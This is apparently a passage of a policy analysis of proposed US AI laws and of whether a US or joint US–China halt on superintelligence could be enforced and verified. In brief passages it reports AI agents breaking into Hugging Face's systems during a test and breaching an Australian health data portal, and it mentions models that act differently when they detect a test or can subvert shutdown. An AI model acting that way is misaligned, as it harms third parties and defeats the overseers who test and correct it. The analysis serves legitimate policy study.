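WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two more proposals, neither of which would create a veto. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are revising a bill that would reportedly make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harm their models do.

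### Licensing on the model of drugs and reactors

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, must now approve a new drug before it can be sold, but under a 1938 law a company could start selling one 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. A busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let it onto the market without deciding that it was safe.

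In 1962, Congress replaced the FDA's veto over new drugs with a requirement that companies get its approval before selling them. But the agency still uses a veto rule for human trials, which can begin 30 days after a company files its plan unless the agency stops them. An AI law could similarly let training begin 30 days after notice unless an agency blocks it, but require approval before release.

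Approving AI would differ from approving medicines in two ways. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If an AI regulator took that long, many models would be obsolete before it approved them, although some supporters of a veto would welcome the delay. Tests also reveal less about AI. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a regulator can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. With a billion requests a day, it could still fail almost a million times daily. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

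Nuclear regulators used to give separate permission to build a reactor and to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973 and cost about $6 billion. It never ran commercially, largely because local governments refused to help plan an evacuation. Regulators later introduced a combined licence so that companies could settle most safety questions before spending the money. A combined licence would be difficult for AI because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do. A regulator that licensed training would therefore have to remain free to refuse the finished model, and the developer would have to risk losing its investment.

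### One training run under three laws

Suppose a developer wants to start training a model on 1 March 2027, using 100,000 chips in a data centre that is already running. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take 90 days and use about 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer plans to use the model for its own research from June and sell it from September. Suppose also, unrealistically, that one of the following three bills had become law on 1 January.

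Under S. 4214, the run, the internal use and the release would all go ahead. The moratorium forbids only building and upgrading data centres, and Congress would probably not have passed the product-review law by September. The moratorium would affect the company later, when it wanted a data centre ten times as large for its next model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the run would also start without permission. The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent assessors, but the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write rules for licensing the assessors. The public would depend on the company to notice danger and report it. If staff reported on 20 April that the half-trained model could help design a biological weapon, and the Commerce Secretary suspended training that day, the provisional order would lapse by 4 June. A final order issued on 4 June would last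 until 2 September.

If the Secretary missed the June deadline, the company could resume. He could not issue another provisional order for the same danger unless the facts had changed materially, and he could not issue a final order without a provisional one in force. Keeping the model suspended for two years would take a final order and seven renewals. If the Secretary had a 90% chance of making each renewal on time, he would have a 48% chance of making all seven (0.9⁷). The 90-day limit protects companies from orders that officials have forgotten, but it also means a distracted Secretary could let a dangerous project restart.

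Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the company could not start on 1 March because the new agency would not be ready. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and took until January 2013, 30 months after the law, to issue its main mortgage rules. On the same timetable, the AI agency would not have rules until mid-2029. A determined president could move much faster, but then the agency might have little idea how to judge the model.

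### Falling training costs

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act both start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then about 13 months later the developer in the example could match its 2027 model with fewer than 10^26 operations. A second company could then train an equally dangerous model that neither law would cover.

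The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse because it would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes this limit. Yet the Act directs officials to set a threshold that captures dangerous models and to take account of more efficient algorithms, which would normally call for a lower threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would allow a lower threshold, but only if Congress and the president enacted a resolution.

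The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, covering systems whose computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, developers can use twice as many operations before reaching the threshold. Better algorithms also help developers stay below it by reducing the computation they need. The bill partly makes up for this by having officials update the definition every year.

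A law could lower its computation threshold automatically. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and halved every eight months would fall to 1.6 × 10^24 after four years. A cluster of 1,000 chips could perform that many operations in about 45 days, so the regulator would have to deal with universities and ordinary companies as well as a few very large ones. A better approach is to use computation to decide which developers must report to the regulator, and let the regulator add smaller models that do badly in tests. The EU already allows its officials to do something similar.

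Better algorithms would weaken S. 4214 less, because it covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have certain dense or liquid-cooled equipment. But the bill does not define "at scale", so a company could claim that a small site is exempt, and an official could claim that the moratorium covers almost any site.

### What counts as superintelligence

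Sanders and Casar's bill summary covers any system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. GPT-6 Astra may already meet the first test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, Brockman said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

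Other statements from Sanders' office define the banned systems differently. One in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", so a system that only matched people might be legal. That statement would also ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, whereas the summary would have the agency supervise the removal of such abilities. In an announcement from his office, Sanders says he wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", which could include models that have already escaped their test environments.

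S. 2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Words such as "potentially" and "plausibly" are open to dispute, but this matters less than it would in a ban, because the bill uses the definition to set out what officials should study.

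Vagueness matters more in a law that could send people to prison for 20 years, because American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law about crimes that posed a serious potential risk of injury, because judges could not apply it consistently. A ban on AI that could disempower humanity might meet the same objection. Congress could reduce the problem by having the agency publish its tests in advance and by punishing only people who knowingly defied an order about a specific system.

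The FRONTIER Act uses thresholds of deaths and dollars instead of the word "superintelligence". These thresholds are easier to apply after an accident, but the Secretary has to act before one. He would still have to predict whether a model was likely to kill 50 people, and the company's own experts could dispute his prediction.

### Capture by the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to gain control of their regulators and use them for their own benefit. Regulators depend on companies for information, and many later take jobs at those companies. A partial remedy is to separate the job of regulating an industry from the job of promoting it. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split the jobs between two agencies in 1974.

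The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American business. A new under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a Senate vote, would write the rules, license the assessors and receive accident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives the office no budget and no special power to hire technical experts. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the existing testing centre. If the office had no experts of its own, it would have to rely on experts who work for the developers or the assessors.

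The largest developers would choose and hire their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. In aircraft regulation, which Amodei takes as a model for AI, American regulators similarly let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

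The bill has some defences against this. Assessors would need to prove they are independent of the industry, and could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. It would be safer still if the government assigned an assessor to each developer and collected the fee itself, so that a strict assessor would not risk losing the client.

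Sanders and Casar's agency would have the clearer mission of protecting the public rather than promoting the industry. But the people best qualified to staff or advise it would often come from the companies it oversaw. Congress is open to industry pressure too. Under S. 4214, though, the industry would at least have to win a public vote in Congress to lift the moratorium, whereas a company can get a favourable definition from an agency without most voters noticing.

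### Use inside the company before release

A law that regulates only release would miss a model that a developer keeps for itself. S. 2938 has this gap because it defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use an untested model for its own research indefinitely. The company would still have to join the programme and hand over information on request, so officials might learn of a danger, but the bill would give them no power to stop the company from using the model. S. 4214 would also require product reviews only before release.

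The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would probably cover OpenAI's unreleased models, because OpenAI sells other systems that qualify. It would not cover a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but sold nothing. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack did not count. The government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that a test which breaks into another company is no longer in one.

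The FRONTIER Act and Sanders and Casar's bill both cover models that developers use internally. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from these models, and would let the assessors of the largest developers inspect records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so even an assessor who met that deadline could have reported it too late. A law could require an immediate alert and require the developer to suspend the model until the Secretary replied.

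## Whether one country's veto can hold

No American law could stop a developer in China from building a system that Congress had forbidden. Opponents of a veto conclude that it would be futile, because others would build the system anyway, or harmful, because an authoritarian government might then have it first. This argument needs three premises:

1. Rivals are close enough behind to catch up during the halt.
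2. They can keep advancing without the country that stops.
3. They want to build the system that it refused.

If all three are true, a halt by one country delays the system only a little and changes who owns it, but the delay could be much longer if one is false. Most of the debate is about China, since a US law would cover most of the leading Western developers.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

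According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, even though it works for a rival government, because it chose its tests in advance and some were not public.

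Stanford's annual AI Index shows a smaller gap, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead (cited in Caixin Global, 2026), but a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. When Epoch AI compared the two groups this year, open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average, which amounted to 8 points on an index where GPT-5.2 scores about 152, or roughly 5%.

The China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap between US and Chinese AI "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and that China's lag might grow to nine months.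 The gap is especially wide in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a British and American test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%.

An American halt of up to about six months would probably leave American developers ahead, but their lead would not last through a ten-year halt.

### Whether they could continue alone

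A follower can move quickly partly because it can learn from the leader. In September three US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it. If they do, an American halt would slow them down too, because they would have no newer American models to copy. China could then take longer than seven months to build the forbidden system after the United States stopped, even if it trails by only seven months now.

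China is also short of chips. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. At the speed assumed earlier, 880,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in just over three days. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad until November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a new rule now requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with American headquarters are exempt.

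Chinese chips are so far a weak substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's next AI chip will run models at about one twenty-fifth the speed of Nvidia's Rubin, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity can't replace chips China doesn't have.

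If other countries halted AI development, China could probably continue alone, but more slowly than it advances now. The slower pace depends on the United States and its allies keeping their export controls during the halt. Better algorithms and a growing Chinese chip industry would make those controls less effective over time.

### Whether China wants superintelligence

The Chinese government's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2025 AI Plus policy mostly encourages industry and the public to use AI, and sets no target for superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

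President Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The remark doesn't commit China to stopping anything, but the Communist Party values political control so highly that it has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control. China already screens chatbots, mainly for political content, before companies offer them to the public. It could therefore enforce a halt at home if its leaders wanted one, though they might want one only if the United States stopped too.

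### The choice as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, each scores 0. A country that builds it safely and alone gains 60, and the other loses 60. If both build it safely, each gains 10. If there is a disaster, each loses 200. Each attempt has the same, independent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows the expected result for the United States.

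| Chance of disaster per attempt | Both stop | Only the US builds | Only China builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 57 | −61 | 6 |
| 10% | 0 | 34 | −74 | −30 |
| 30% | 0 | −18 | −102 | −97 |
| 40% | 0 | −44 | −116 | −124 |

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being unsafe, for example, building alone is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 200 = 34. If both build, both attempts are safe with probability 0.81, so the result is 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 200, or about −30.

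At a 1% chance of disaster, both countries build and end up better off than if they had stopped. At 10%, the United States does better by building whether or not China does, and China can reason the same way. Each then gets −30, when both could have had 0 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an American veto alone would lower the American result to −74. Only a joint halt helps, and each side would be tempted to cheat on it.

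At 30%, the United States should stop if China stops but build if China builds. A joint halt is easier to keep at this level because a country that trusts the other to stop gains nothing by cheating. At 40%, the United States should stop even if China goes ahead. With these payoffs, the best choice changes at about 2.4%, 23% and 33%.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If Americans thought it as bad as a disaster, a loss of 200, they should never stop alone while China builds, however dangerous the technology. If they put the loss at 30 instead of 60, they should stop alone when the risk is above about 19% rather than 33%.

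The table also assumes that any country that tries to build powerful AI will succeed. If China might fail, then at 30% danger the United States should stop alone when China's chance of success is below about 79%, so evidence about Chinese chips could change the decision. At 10% danger, that evidence wouldn't change the decision, because the United States would prefer to build even if China had given up, so someone who thinks the danger is that low can't give China as the reason for going ahead.

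Amodei's 25% estimate covers more than extinction. If that is the risk when both countries build, each country's attempt has about a 13% chance of causing disaster. In that range, neither country would stop alone, but both would gain from stopping together. Amodei rejects a halt, and he could defend this by saying that safe AI is worth far more than 10.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Americans put it at 40% and Chinese leaders at 10%, the United States stops and China builds. Convincing Chinese leaders would then do more good than a larger American lead. Real governments also choose more than once, so a country that leads by seven months could stop for one month, see whether its rival responds, and resume if it doesn't.

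### Whether democracies have to lead

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. The Trump administration also wants a lead, but not in order to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

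A serious democratic argument against relying on one country's veto is that it could fail to protect anyone's right to choose. If Americans vote to refuse superintelligence and China builds it, leaders whom no voter can remove will have decided the matter. They could then use the system for surveillance and military power that would make their rule permanent.

Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, replies that no lead ever feels large enough. People in Washington told her they would be more comfortable slowing down if the United States were further ahead, but nobody could say how far. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. The public would then keep a formal veto but never be able to use it.

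Congress could require American developers to slow down whenever their lead over the best Chinese model exceeds a set length, such as six months on the government's own tests. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead would already meet that condition. Defenders of the race who reject six months should be able to say how long a lead would be enough.

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival with export controls, which gives it time for safety work, or by letting its AI improve itself, which uses up that time. The Trump administration has been inconsistent even about export controls. It allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Trump has suggested that China could buy the better Blackwell chips in two or three years.

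For an American lead over China to protect democracy, the United States must also remain democratic. A president who had escaped the checks on his power could use superintelligence against his own citizens, so their votes could be at risk even if the United States built it first.

### How two rivals could check a joint halt

Each country would have to catch cheating before the cheat finished. Inspectors could do this in three ways:

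1. **Count chips.** Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each one and track its owner. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.
2. **Find data centres.** At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts. Satellites and grid records can reveal a site of that size.
3. **Check what the chips do.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training. Inspectors would compare a sample of these with the developer's declared training records.

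Random sampling works well on chips a country has declared. If 1% of them are being used for forbidden training, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Hidden chips are a bigger problem. If the world has 10 million suitable chips and inspectors lose track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The trouble American agents had with Megaspeed suggests that inspectors could easily lose track of 1%. A joint halt would be easier to verify if it applied only to much larger runs, although better algorithms would make smaller runs more dangerous each year.

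The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, does similar work for nuclear material. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, seal it and compare it with the records. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and the agency uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments then agreed to give inspectors more access to undeclared sites. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

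The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but can't punish a country itself. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so an AI agency on this model could not count on it to act against either of them. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other country resumed its own work, so that country would need to keep its chips and staff ready.

A closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Missiles are easier to inspect than AI, which can be copied onto a disk. Companies would also fear that inspectors might steal their methods, which is one reason to have the chips report as little as possible.

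### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

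Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could help a later agreement, because governments that trust the same tests are more likely to agree about the danger.

When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons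 in 2024.

The incident channel won't work without domestic laws. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

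None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

### People with no vote in the decision

If everyone whose interests are at stake should have a say, an American vote can't be enough, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The other 96% would share the disaster if the US government allowed superintelligence and it went wrong, and they would lose the possible benefits if the US enforced a worldwide halt. Smaller harms already cross borders. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

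A global citizens' assembly would represent these people most directly. A 2021 assembly on climate change brought together 100 people from around the world, but no government had to follow its advice. An assembly of 100 on AI would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. The assembly could still tell negotiators which risks people in poorer countries would accept, and for what benefits.

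The United Nations represents governments rather than people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it, but neither can forbid anything. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. China has set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

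*AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AGI project run by a coalition of democracies. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Sharing control among several governments would then be safer than leaving it to one, because the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, roughly in proportion to its population, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens. The countries would renegotiate the arrangement after some years.

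Forethought would leave authoritarian countries out, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters matters much more than going from 100 million to 8 billion, but the billions of people left out have little reason to accept this.

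Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and promises that it would respect their sovereignty. But the coalition could break those promises once it had superintelligence, and Forethought admits that frightened outsiders might steal the model or attack the project. The proposal is also a plan for building AGI, and it would give partner countries a veto only if the rules let any one of them stop the work.

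A few small countries already have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea dominates advanced memory. If these countries refused exports to everyone, they could limit the supply of new chips for American developers as well as Chinese ones.

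A Dutch block on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would work slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego. And the Netherlands' 18 million people have no better claim than Americans to decide for the world. But the Dutch government could make exports conditional on a joint halt or on international inspection, which would give people outside the United States and China some influence over the terms.
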